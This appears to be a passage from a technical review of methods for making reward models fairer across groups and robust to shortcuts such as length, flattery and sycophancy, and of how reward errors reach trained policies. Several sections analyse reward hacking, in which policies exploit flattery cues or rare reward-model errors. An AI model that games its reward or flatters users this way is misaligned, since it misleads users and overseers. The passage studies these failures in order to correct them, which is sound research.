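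*TPO* (2026) extends the worst-case idea to labels and prompts as well as group weights. It includes a proof that allowing for changed labels keeps the ideal gap between two responses from growing without limit, which should reduce overconfidence when labels are unreliable.

### FaRM: pushing scores together

Li and colleagues take a different approach with FaRM, which changes the scores directly instead of reweighting groups. It trains on pairs of GPT-4o's role-played answers to the same controversial question, each in a different group's voice. Starting from a trained reward model with parameters $\theta_0$, FaRM minimises

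$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,a_1) - r(x,a_2))^2\big] + \lambda\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

The squared difference pushes the two answers' scores together, and the other term keeps the model close to the original. At $\lambda = 1$, leaving the model unchanged minimizes the loss. At $\lambda = 0$, a model that gives every answer the same score also minimizes the loss, although it can't rank responses.

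| Measure | Gemma, 2B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement disparity | 0.059 → 0.034 | 0.055 → 0.031 |
| Mean squared score difference | 0.534 → 0.078 | 2.671 → 0.447 |
| Chat | 94.4 → 88.8 | 91.6 → 81.8 |
| Chat Hard | 40.8 → 37.8 | 84.9 → 73.9 |
| Safety | 49.9 → 45.4 | 92.7 → 87.5 |
| Reasoning | 76.4 → 71.1 | 94.5 → 86.1 |

The Llama model's error rate more than doubled on Chat, from 8.4% to 18.2%, and on Reasoning, from 5.5% to 13.9%, though Li and colleagues call this a slight compromise. They chose $\lambda$ using results on the test data, so the fairness gains may be somewhat overstated.

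Some of the fall in disparity could come from lower accuracy. A model that guesses agrees with every group half the time, so moving closer to guessing narrows the gaps. The Llama model's average over the four categories fell from 90.9 to 82.3, which removed about a fifth of its advantage over chance. If its agreement with people moved towards 50% by the same proportion, the disparity would fall from 0.055 to about 0.044, nearly half of the observed drop. But Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for some badly served groups, which lower accuracy alone wouldn't explain.

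FaRM's target of equal scores is also questionable. Suppose an answer in one group's voice scores 2 points higher on one question and 2 points lower on another because its quality varies. Neither group has an overall advantage, but FaRM's loss is 4 on both questions. Penalising only the average difference would remove a constant gap between the groups without erasing differences in quality. Equal scores make more sense for the same answer in two dialects, if the translation is good and users have no preference between the two versions.

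FaRM's training data also contain no judgments by members of the groups, so the loss gives the model no direct information about which answers they prefer. Li and colleagues note that the method requires answers labelled by group, which may be unavailable because of privacy or cost.

### PAFO: combining specialists

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) try to improve accuracy for people with rare preferences without lowering it for the majority. They use personalised reward models, which receive the prompt, the response, examples of the user's past behaviour and a learned vector for that user.

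They first train a reward model on everyone's pairs, which mostly learns the majority's preferences. They then make a copy and train it further on minority pairs, producing a minority specialist. The final model starts as a copy of a minority specialist and trains on everyone's pairs, with a loss that combines two targets:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{CE}(\sigma(m_T), \sigma(m_S))\big]$$

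$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and CE is the cross-entropy between two predicted probabilities. $m_S$ is the final model's score gap, and $m_T$ is the gap from the specialist for that user's group. If the majority-oriented model scores the wrong response 1 point higher in a minority pair and the minority specialist scores the right one 2 points higher, the final model is trained towards the specialist's probability of 0.88 for the right response. Group labels are needed only during training, to choose the specialist.

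Zhao and colleagues tested this on two datasets, Personal-LLM and DSP, in which minorities made up 15% of the users.

| Reward model | Personal-LLM: minority | Personal-LLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personalised | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Personalised, minority upweighted | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
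| Minority specialist | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Compared with the ordinary reward model, PAFO raised minority accuracy by 18 points on Personal-LLM and 43 on DSP, while majority accuracy barely changed or rose. But personalisation accounted for 14 of the 18 points and 38 of the 43. The ordinary model's minority accuracy on DSP was 31.5%, well below chance, which suggests that the groups disagreed and the model needed information about the user.

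PAFO was about 5 points more accurate for minorities than the personalised model on each dataset. The Personal-LLM gain is uncertain because the figures are consistent with only 300 minority test pairs, which would give a margin of error of about 5 points. The DSP gain is more reliable because the test set appears to be about five times as large. PAFO beat simply upweighting minority pairs by less than 2 points for minorities on both datasets, though on DSP it also avoided most of the majority's loss in accuracy. The minority specialists were still 8 to 12 points more accurate for minorities than PAFO, so combining the models kept only about a third of the benefit of specialising.

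The results also don't show that every group gained. DSP has three minority preference types, each with 5% of the users, but the main results combine them, so accuracy could have fallen for one type while rising for the other two. PAFO defines its groups by how common a preference is, so it doesn't require developers to record anyone's religion or ethnicity. But with real users, developers would need enough of each person's past choices to tell whether their preferences are rare.

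## Can the worst group be protected without group labels?

Group DRO and PAFO require a group label for every training pair. Other methods need group labels only for a small held-out set, or not at all. Most of these methods target shortcuts and don't resolve disagreement between people.

### Refitting the last layer

The method that takes the least compute is to train a classifier in the ordinary way, freeze everything except the final layer, and fit a new final layer on examples the network hasn't seen. In the best-known version, deep feature reweighting (DFR), this held-out set has equal numbers of examples from every group. DFR relies on the network having learned both the shortcut and the real reason for the label, with the final layer giving the shortcut too much weight.

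In a reward model with a linear head, freezing the representation turns Bradley-Terry training into logistic regression on difference vectors:

$$\min_w \; \sum_{\text{held-out pairs}} \log\big(1 + e^{-w \cdot (h_c - h_r)}\big)$$

Suppose that in each pair, exactly one response flatters the user and exactly one, possibly the same one, is accurate. The flattering response wins 90% of the time and, independently, the accurate one wins 80% of the time. The best weights are log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 for flattery and log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 for accuracy. The flattering response therefore always scores higher, so the model is right on 90% of all pairs but on none of those where the flattering response lost. Refitting on a balanced held-out set, where the flattering response wins half the time, reduces the flattery weight to zero. The model then always prefers the accurate response and is right on 80% of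 pairs in both groups. This raises worst-group accuracy from 0% to 80% but lowers average accuracy from 90% to 80%.

LaBonte and colleagues had found that refitting helped even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set, which they called a "free lunch". Hill and colleagues tested two explanations. One was that the representations of training examples contract towards their class average, which the majority dominates, while those of held-out examples don't. But this contraction did not occur on any of four datasets within the usual training time, or even after three times as long.

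The other explanation was that the held-out sets had been better balanced than they seemed. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for ordinary training and for refitting, while keeping the amount of data constant. Refitting clearly beat ordinary training only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, worst-group accuracy after refitting correlated closely with that of a network trained from the start with the same balance (r > 0.9). The earlier gains came partly from a validation set that was more balanced than the training data, and partly from a poor balancing method that had weakened the baseline.

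Balancing the classes, such as toxic and non-toxic comments, often balances the groups somewhat too, without group labels. This doesn't work for preference pairs, because each pair already has exactly one chosen and one rejected response.

### Using the model's errors to find the group

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) refits the last layer with extra weight on examples that the original network got wrong. Apart from an adjustment for class size, each held-out example has a weight proportional to

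$$e^{-\gamma \hat p}$$

where $\hat p$ is the probability that the original network gave to the correct label and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the effect. With $\gamma = 4$, an example with a probability of 0.2 counts 20 times as much as one with 0.95. If the network fails mainly where a shortcut misleads it, those examples gain weight without anyone having to label them.

With preference data, a low probability can also mean that people disagree or that the label is wrong. In the earlier 80–20 example, the pooled model gives A a 0.74 chance of beating B. At $\gamma = 4$, each label for B would count 6.8 times as much as a label for A, so B's share of the total weight would rise from 26% to 71%. The refitted model would then rank B first, which is wrong for the majority. The ranking reverses at any $\gamma$ above about 2.2.

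### Finding shortcuts automatically

Another way to replace group labels is to search the data for possible shortcuts and define the groups by them. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this search for text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. The method keeps the patterns that pass statistical tests for predicting a label in one part of the data and again in another.

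The next step checks whether the classifier uses each pattern. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and a second language model checks the edits. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls far enough, the pattern counts as a shortcut. This check is useful because a pattern can predict the label without affecting the classifier. In one case, the odds of a label were ten times higher when a pattern was present, but neither classifier tested relied on it.

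Each pattern then defines groups by whether it is present and what the label is. Ravuru and Srivastava sampled these groups equally and refitted the last layer. On CivilComments, they measured accuracy on 16 groups, each pairing a label (toxic or non-toxic) with one of eight identities a comment might mention, such as a religion. The table shows the lowest of the 16 accuracies, averaged over three runs.

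| Training | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Last layer refitted on the discovered groups | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Whole network fine-tuned on the discovered groups | 67.0% | 71.8% |

BERT and RoBERTa are widely used language models. The gains of 13 and 16 points are far larger than the variation between runs, and BERT's average accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. The search found patterns for six of the eight identities, missing only "male" and "female".

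Ravuru and Srivastava say this matches the 70.1% that DFR achieved with hand-labelled groups. But according to Hill and colleagues, the study behind that figure merged all the identities into one attribute, so the two results are minimums over different sets of groups and aren't exactly comparable.

Refitting the last layer on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task, lowered BERT's accuracy by 3.4 points without improving robustness. A method that changed the whole network worked better. It trained the main model alongside a small one that received only the patterns, so the main model had to learn what the patterns couldn't explain. This raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points on HANS, a test in which word overlap between the sentences is misleading.

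These experiments tested ordinary classifiers, not reward models. Ravuru and Srivastava did search RewardBench 2 for patterns, but they did not check whether any reward model used them. In the Safety category, the strongest pattern was an apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161. Refusing is the correct response to many of those prompts, so this pattern may often be the reason for the label rather than a shortcut. In Focus, most of the top patterns concerned length and formatting in the rejected response. None of the 95 candidate patterns was significant for precise instructions, the category on which reward models did worst, so the low accuracy there may have little to do with simple surface cues.

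### Whitening the representation

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, tried to reduce reliance on shortcuts without identifying them at all. Developers usually add a penalty on large weights when they fit a linear classifier. This penalty makes some directions in the representation cheaper to use than others. If $v_j$ is the effect on the output of moving one standard deviation along direction $j$, and $\lambda_j$ is the variance in that direction, the penalty is

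$$\tau \sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

where $\tau$ sets its strength. A direction with a variance of 25 can have the same effect on the output as one with a variance of 1 for a twenty-fifth of the penalty. If the shortcut varies a lot between examples and the real cause varies little, the classifier will favour the shortcut. Whitening rescales the representation so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions are correlated, which removes this advantage.

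On Waterbirds, whitening before fitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points. It also helped significantly on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words, the shortcut in MultiNLI, may not be a high-variance feature and may sometimes be needed to classify the sentences correctly.

The same calculation applies to the difference vectors of a reward model, but it could help or hurt. Length may well be a high-variance direction, and so may usefulness. Whitening would make both harder to use. It also requires estimating how thousands of entries vary together, which is unreliable with a few hundred pairs. Holstege and colleagues used a statistical correction for this problem.

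### Which methods still need group labels?

Many methods that avoid group labels in training still use them to balance the held-out set or to choose settings.

| Method | Group labels needed |
|---|---|
| Group DRO | The whole training set |
| SCER | The whole training set |
| DFR | The whole held-out set |
| AFR | Part of the validation set |
| NeuronTune | None |
| Refitting on discovered groups | None, because the patterns define the groups |
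| Whitening | None |

NeuronTune removes entries of the representation that tend to be high when the network makes mistakes, then refits the last layer. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents SCER, which penalises a classifier for relying on differences between groups that have the same label. SCER finds those differences by averaging the representations in each group, so it requires a group label for every training example. Discovered patterns can also supply these labels, and SCER reached about 67% worst-group accuracy on CivilComments when Ravuru and Srivastava used them.

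Measuring worst-group accuracy requires group labels, even when training doesn't. For example, a developer who whitens a reward model's representation can't tell whether this helped speakers of a dialect unless the test set identifies which pairs are theirs.

### Causal rewards

Developers who already suspect a particular shortcut can train the reward model to ignore it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the researchers did this with counterfactual training pairs. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, change the loss instead. Their goal is counterfactual invariance, which means that changing only the shortcut $Z$ would leave the score unchanged:

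$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

$T(z)$ is the prompt and response as they would have been if the shortcut had the value $z$. For length, checking this directly would require rewriting each response at many lengths without changing anything else. Wang and colleagues therefore enforce a weaker condition that any invariant score must meet in their causal model, which is that scores are statistically independent of $Z$. They sort responses into $M$ bins, for instance by length, and minimise

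$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are.

This "unconditional" penalty can apply even to a reward model that ignores length. Suppose the model scores every chosen response 2 and every rejected one 0, purely on quality, and the longer response is better in 70% of pairs. Longer responses then average 1.4 and shorter ones 0.6. The penalty pushes these averages together, even though some of the correlation between length and score is legitimate, since a longer answer may explain more. Wang and colleagues' "conditional" version applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses, so it would be zero in this example.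 However, it relies on the labels being correct. If annotators chose long answers only for their length, the conditional penalty would not correct the resulting difference in average scores.

To test sycophancy, the researchers added "Yes, you are right" to the start of the chosen response in 80% of pairs and the rejected response in the other 20%. They then trained policies against each reward model and measured the share of test prompts for which all 50 sampled responses contained the phrase. That share was 92.7% with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. But the user's suggested answer was correct in every prompt, so the test measures how well the penalty stops the policy from repeating the phrase, not whether the policy would stop endorsing false beliefs.

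In another test, the policies classified reviews as positive or negative. In the training data, a concept such as food was tied to positive sentiment. Wang and colleagues report accuracy on reviews with and without each of three concepts, which makes six groups per dataset. The table shows the lowest of the six accuracies.

| Reward model | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon shoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.3% | 69.9% | 38.3% |
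| Conditional penalty | 97.2% | 54.8% | 80.0% |
| Unconditional penalty | 94.4% | 85.3% | 38.3% |

Each version of the penalty greatly improved worst-group performance on two datasets, but the conditional penalty lowered it by 15 points on IMDB and the unconditional one made no difference on Amazon. On IMDB, the conditional penalty also reduced measured bias for all three concepts. For music, the bias score fell from 13.5 to 2.9, but accuracy on reviews that mention music also fell, from 74% to 56%. As with FaRM, lower accuracy may explain some of the drop in bias.

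CARD (2025) is another method for making reward models ignore a shortcut. Its baseline had a worst-case accuracy of 0.47 under sycophancy bias and 0.31 under concept bias.

### The PRISM method

The PRISM method, which has nothing to do with the PRISM dataset, handles several named shortcuts at once. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, measure features $\Phi_j$ of each response, such as length, variety of vocabulary, and sycophancy as rated by GPT-4o. The loss for a batch of pairs is the average of

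$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - \lambda_1 K(y_c, y_r)\big)$$

plus a penalty for correlation between the scores and the features:

$$\lambda_2 \sum_j \text{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2$$

The kernel $K$ measures how similar the two responses' features are. It is 1 when the features are identical and near 0 when they are very different. Because $K$ is subtracted, the model needs a larger score gap when the shortcuts can't separate the responses, so those pairs influence training more. The effect is small, since $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1. With a score gap of 1 and $K = 1$, the loss rises from 0.31 to 0.34.

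The choice of features is questionable because they include GPT-4o's ratings of helpfulness and creativity, which a good reward model should presumably follow. Penalising correlation with helpfulness could remove some of what the model is supposed to learn.

The reward model trained this way, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, scored 87.8% on RewardBench, slightly above the best baseline (87.0%). In Ye and colleagues' comparison on RM-Bench, it had the highest average but not the highest accuracy on Hard pairs, where style favours the wrong response.

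| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM method | 90.6% | 76.3% | 46.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 84.6% | 72.2% | 50.2% | 69.0% |

By the earlier formula, accuracies of 90.6% on Easy pairs and 46.9% on Hard pairs mean that style counted slightly more than content. The models differ in training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the method. But a model that had stopped using style would have similar accuracy on Easy and Hard pairs.

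Yet Ye and colleagues found almost no correlation between this model's scores and length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench. This may be partly because the features they list don't include markdown formatting, which RM-Bench varies. Another possibility is that they measured the correlation across responses to different prompts. Suppose two responses to one prompt have 100 and 200 words and score 2 and 3, while two responses to another prompt have 300 and 400 words and score 1.5 and 2.5. The correlation between length and score is zero, but the longer response to each prompt scores higher. The training penalty has the same flaw, because it uses correlation across a whole batch. Correlating the difference in score within each pair with the difference in length would avoid this.

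### Splitting the representation

CausalRM doesn't require developers to name the shortcut. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the hidden representation $h$ into a "causal" part $z^c$ and a "non-causal" part $z^{nc}$, and the reward head receives only $z^c$. The model trains on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}^{c} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}^{nc} - \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

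$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss. The two KL terms limit how much information each part can hold, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the error in reconstructing $h$ from both parts together. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of an extra head, the adversary, that predicts people's preferences from $z^{nc}$. Training updates the adversary to lower this loss and the rest of the network to raise it, which should remove anything that predicts preferences from $z^{nc}$.

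In theory, this design can't separate a strong shortcut from a real reason for the label, because both predict preferences in the training data. If people usually chose the longer response, the adversary could predict their choices from length, so training would push length out of $z^{nc}$. The reconstruction term would then favour storing length in $z^c$, where the reward head can use it. Only the limit on information in $z^c$ counters this, and it would remove weak predictors before strong ones.

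The method may still help in practice. Yang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on maths and dialogue, and report that CausalRM was more accurate than existing methods, produced better policies, and was less sensitive to length and sycophancy. If it does help, much of the improvement probably comes from the limit on information.

### When one bias replaces another

Removing a shortcut can make another one matter more. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) finds that suppressing one bias redirects optimisation towards another.

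A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point per unit of real quality, 2 per unit of extra length and 1 per unit of flattery. Developers train a policy against it and stop when the policy has moved a fixed distance from where it started. The policy gains the most reward by moving in proportion to these weights. If the distance is 1, quality rises by 0.41, length by 0.82 and flattery by 0.41. If the developers first remove the reward for length, the same distance gives 0.71 for quality, 0 for length and 0.71 for flattery. Answers improve, but flattery also increases by 73%, and a test that measured only length would miss that increase.

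Wang and colleagues' test for discrimination shows a similar pattern. They applied their penalty to mentions of demographic groups, then measured how much a person's age, race and gender affected the trained policy's decisions about them. In scenarios that only implied these attributes, the conditional penalty cut the effect of age from 0.26 to 0.06 and the average effect from 0.22 to 0.16, but the effect of gender rose from 0.18 to 0.26. The published figures have no error ranges, so the rise could be due to chance. A developer who checked only age or the average would have missed it.

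Reducing errors in one group can also increase them in another group defined by the same shortcut. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava compared two versions of the method that trains a second model on the patterns, one using the patterns they discovered and the other using common insults. For all eight identities, the classifier based on the discovered patterns wrongly flagged fewer non-toxic comments mentioning the identity but missed more toxic ones. Its worst-group accuracy was 3.4 points lower as a result.

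Tests of these methods should therefore cover shortcuts that the training did not target, and report accuracy both where each shortcut agrees with the label and where it doesn't. No fixed list will include every shortcut, so developers could also run a search like UNMASK's on the pairs the corrected reward model gets wrong, to find out what the model now relies on.

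## Do a reward model's group failures reach the trained model?

Users never see a reward model's scores, so a group failure affects them only if it changes the policy that answers them, the answers a system selects, or the data that developers keep for training.

### From scores to behaviour

For the usual training objective, with reward $r$ and KL weight β, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

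where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. An offset shared by all answers to a prompt cancels because it multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor.

When a reward model ranks two responses in the wrong order for a group, the error carries over to the trained model. Suppose the starting model gives the two responses equally often, and the reward model gives the one the group dislikes a score 0.5 points higher. The optimal policy then gives the disliked response 62% of the time if the KL penalty weight β is 1, and 99% of the time if β is 0.1.

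Even tiny score differences can have a strong effect when training standardises the scores for each prompt, as NVIDIA's team did. Group Relative Policy Optimization, the baseline in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026), also does this. If four English answers score 0, 1, 2 and 3, and four Hebrew answers score 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3, both sets become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A reward model whose scores barely separate the Hebrew answers therefore pushes the policy as hard as it does in English. Random errors would partly cancel over many prompts, but a consistent error, such as a preference for longer answers, would accumulate.

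Level shifts between prompts matter when developers filter answers with a fixed threshold, as in the earlier comparison of English and Ukrainian safety responses.

### Errors that a test set misses

Training also moves the policy towards responses that were rare when developers tested the reward model. Suppose a reward model scores every response correctly except for one kind, which the starting model writes once in 1,000 responses. The true reward is 0.1 for that kind and 0.5 for everything else, but the reward model gives the bad kind a score of 1. Its mean squared error is only 0.001 × 0.9² = 0.00081, and a test set of 1,000 pairs would contain about two of the bad responses.

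With β = 0.1, the best policy for this reward writes the bad kind 13% of the time. With β = 0.05, it does so 96% of the time, and the average score rises from 0.50 to 0.98 while the true reward falls from 0.50 to 0.12.

Low average error is therefore not enough to guarantee a good policy. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a bound that shows what else is needed. If $J_{\hat r}$ is the training objective computed with the learned reward and $J_*$ is the same objective with the true reward, then

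$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J_*(\pi)| \le \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(D_\pi \,\|\, D_{\text{train}})}\;\sqrt{L}$$

Here $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution $D_{\text{train}}$, and $D_\pi$ is the distribution of prompts and responses under the trained policy. The first square root is a coverage factor, which equals 1 when the two distributions match and grows as the policy moves away from the training data. In the example, a policy that wrote only the bad kind of response would have a coverage factor of about 32. Multiplying this by the square root of $L$, 0.028, gives 0.9, which is exactly the gap between that policy's score and its true reward.

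The bound requires rewards between 0 and 1 and a finite coverage factor. If the policy can generate something that had no chance of appearing in the training data, the bound gives no guarantee. The bound is only an upper limit, so a large coverage factor doesn't prove that the policy is bad.

Tang and colleagues also show that the coverage factor is at most the product of one factor for prompts and one for responses. If a group writes 1% of the labelled prompts but 20% of the prompts in use, the prompt factor is about 2.2. For the group's own prompts alone it is 10, which is one over the square root of its 1% share. The guarantee for that group is therefore ten times weaker than the average guarantee over the labelled prompts, even before the policy changes its responses.

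*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a related bound on how much worse the trained policy is than the best one. It uses the variance of the reward error instead of the mean square, so adding a constant to every score does not change the bound. Its coverage factor can also be unbounded when the policy produces responses that the labelled data do not cover. The proposed remedy is to choose which responses to label so that this factor stays small. For a minority group, that would mean labelling responses the policy might give the group's members after training, as well as those it gives them now.

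### Reward models that steer an image generator

Image generators offer some of the clearest evidence that demographic differences in scores can change a system's output. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored sets of images that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. Two reward models trained on human preferences, HPS and ImageReward, ranked images of White people highest on average and images of Asian people lowest. The order stayed the same even when the accompanying text was negative, such as "dishonest".

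Gender differences were largest for occupations. The reward models tended to score men higher for jobs that mostly men hold in the US and women higher for jobs that mostly women hold. But they also scored men higher for many majority-female jobs, while they did not score women higher for majority-male jobs. These score shifts depend on the answer, so subtracting a prompt's average score doesn't remove them.

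In a separate experiment, the researchers used the reward models to optimise images. An image generator starts from random noise, and a method called ReNO adjusts that noise step by step to raise the reward, without changing the generator's weights. For each race and gender, they searched for noise that produced a person of that group from a neutral prompt, such as "photo of a doctor". They then ran ReNO for 100 steps and classified the person's apparent race and gender before and after.

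| Reward model | Images of non-White people that changed to White |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

Images that began with a White person nearly always still showed one. ImageReward also changed more than 39% of images of women into images of men. With PickScore, another preference model, the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

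The reward is a much more likely cause of the shift toward White people than general instability, because images of non-White people mostly kept their apparent race when the researchers ran ReNO in reverse, to lower the reward. Instability was a concern because the generators rarely show diverse people by default. The researchers had to search for starting noise that did, so any disturbance might have pushed the image back to a White person. The exact percentages are less certain, because the race classifier relied on image representations from CLIP, which was also one of the reward models tested.

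The experiment never changed the generator's weights, so it is closer to choosing the best of many outputs than to training a policy. Abdel Magid and colleagues argue that the same preferences would skew fine-tuning and dataset filtering, but they did not test either one.

### Changing the reward and training again

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a video model against several image reward models and compared its videos before and after. The prompts described "a person" doing one of 42 activities, such as baking or fishing, and three vision-language models labelled the person's apparent gender and ethnicity.

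Reward models that favoured men or women shifted the gender of the people in the videos in the same direction. Since the starting model was the same and only the reward differed, this is good evidence that the reward caused the shift. Cai and colleagues found a strong imbalance towards White people in the human preference data, which the reward models amplified and passed on. They also built datasets with a chosen demographic mix to test whether developers could steer the bias deliberately.

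Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison for text, with a shortcut instead of a demographic preference. They trained policies from Llama-3 8B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy repeated the phrase "Yes, you are right" far less often when they replaced the ordinary reward model with their conditional version, which shows that a reward model's reliance on a phrase can reach the policy.

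These experiments measured who appears in a video or how often a phrase appears, so they don't show that lower reward accuracy for a group of people produces worse answers for them. Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment with simulated users comes closer to showing this. The minority's win rate was lower when most of the reward model's training data came from the majority, but chance could explain the difference.

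### Language models before and after preference training

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, looked for group differences in nine released language models, all built on Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B. Such models usually go through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference training with a reward model or DPO. The researchers compared versions from different stages to see when a gap appeared.

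In a dialect test, a model had to identify the secret word from a transcript of a word-guessing game whose players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Accuracy differed between dialects by about 1 point before any fine-tuning and by as much as 17.1 points afterwards.

Most of this gap came from supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use a reward model. One fine-tuned version of Mistral gained 29.3 points on American English and 15.2 on Indian English, and another gained 36.3 and 20.3. Preference training then changed accuracy much less. It significantly improved Zephyr's accuracy on American English and had no significant effect on Starling's.

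The initial gap was also small partly because the original models solved only about 5% to 8% of the games, which left no room for a gap of 17 points. Fine-tuning may have revealed an existing difference in how well the models understood each dialect, as well as adding to it.

Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' survey answers with those of people in seven countries. Llama 2's agreement with Americans exceeded its agreement with Jordanians by 0.3 points before fine-tuning and 4.5 afterwards. For Nigerians, the difference went from −2.5 to 3.5. But Meta did not release the version between the two stages of fine-tuning, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of this change came from the reward model.

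In the most direct test, a reward model's preferences among countries mostly did not carry over to the language model trained with it. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the Starling reward model score 181 countries as answers. Its ranking closely matched Americans' opinions of other countries in a 2017 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.93 over the countries in both). Yet the Starling language model, trained with that reward model, ranked countries much as its base model did, and its ranking correlated poorly with the reward model's. The researchers conclude that a reward model has little influence on subjects that don't come up in preference training.

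That conclusion is plausible, but the test could miss a small effect. From the formula for the best policy,

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

so the reward should predict how much an answer's probability changes during training, not how probable the answer is afterwards. A model may find "Canada" far more probable than "Turkmenistan" just because the name is more common. Comparing the change in each country's probability with its reward would be a more sensitive test.

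Ryan and colleagues used released models, so they could not change one training step while holding the others fixed. They leave causal tests to future work.

### Which links rest on experiments?

| Link | Evidence | Did researchers change the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Racial preference in the reward → different people in images | Abdel Magid and colleagues | Yes, but with the generator's weights frozen |
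| Gender preference in the reward → different people in videos | Cai and colleagues | Yes, with training |
| Reward for an agreeable phrase → a policy that repeats it | Wang and colleagues | Yes, with training |
| Country preferences in the reward → the same preferences in a language model | Ryan and colleagues | No, and they found little sign of transfer |
| Preference training → wider dialect gaps | Ryan and colleagues | No, they compared released models |
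| Higher scores for mainstream English → fewer replies in dialect | Mire and colleagues' reward scores | No, the effect on the policy is inferred |
| Different acceptance rates by language → skewed training data | Zhou, Resck and colleagues' reward scores | No, the effect on a trained model is inferred |

Other audits of reward models also infer the effect on the trained model. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) reports that adding a short demographic identifier to responses reveals racial and gender bias in the scores, and warns that this bias may carry over to the trained model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that reward models are sensitive to the writing styles of particular language models, and argues that this can push training towards familiar phrasing. Both predictions follow from how policy training works, but the size of the effect is much harder to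 predict because it depends on β, the training prompts and which responses the policy samples.

### Intervening while the policy trains

Some methods change how the policy learns from the reward model without changing the reward model itself. MaxMin-RLHF raises the lowest reward among known or inferred groups of people. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) instead forms groups from the policy's results during training.

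Their method extends PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. They add a small classifier to the critic that assigns each prompt and response to one of two groups. Training the classifier to make the groups' average returns (total rewards) as different as possible separates easy cases from hard ones. The policy then maximises

$$\bar R - \lambda\, \text{Var}(R_1, R_2)$$

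where $\bar R$ is the average return, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two groups' returns, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalises the difference. The classifier and policy take turns, one widening the gap and the other narrowing it.

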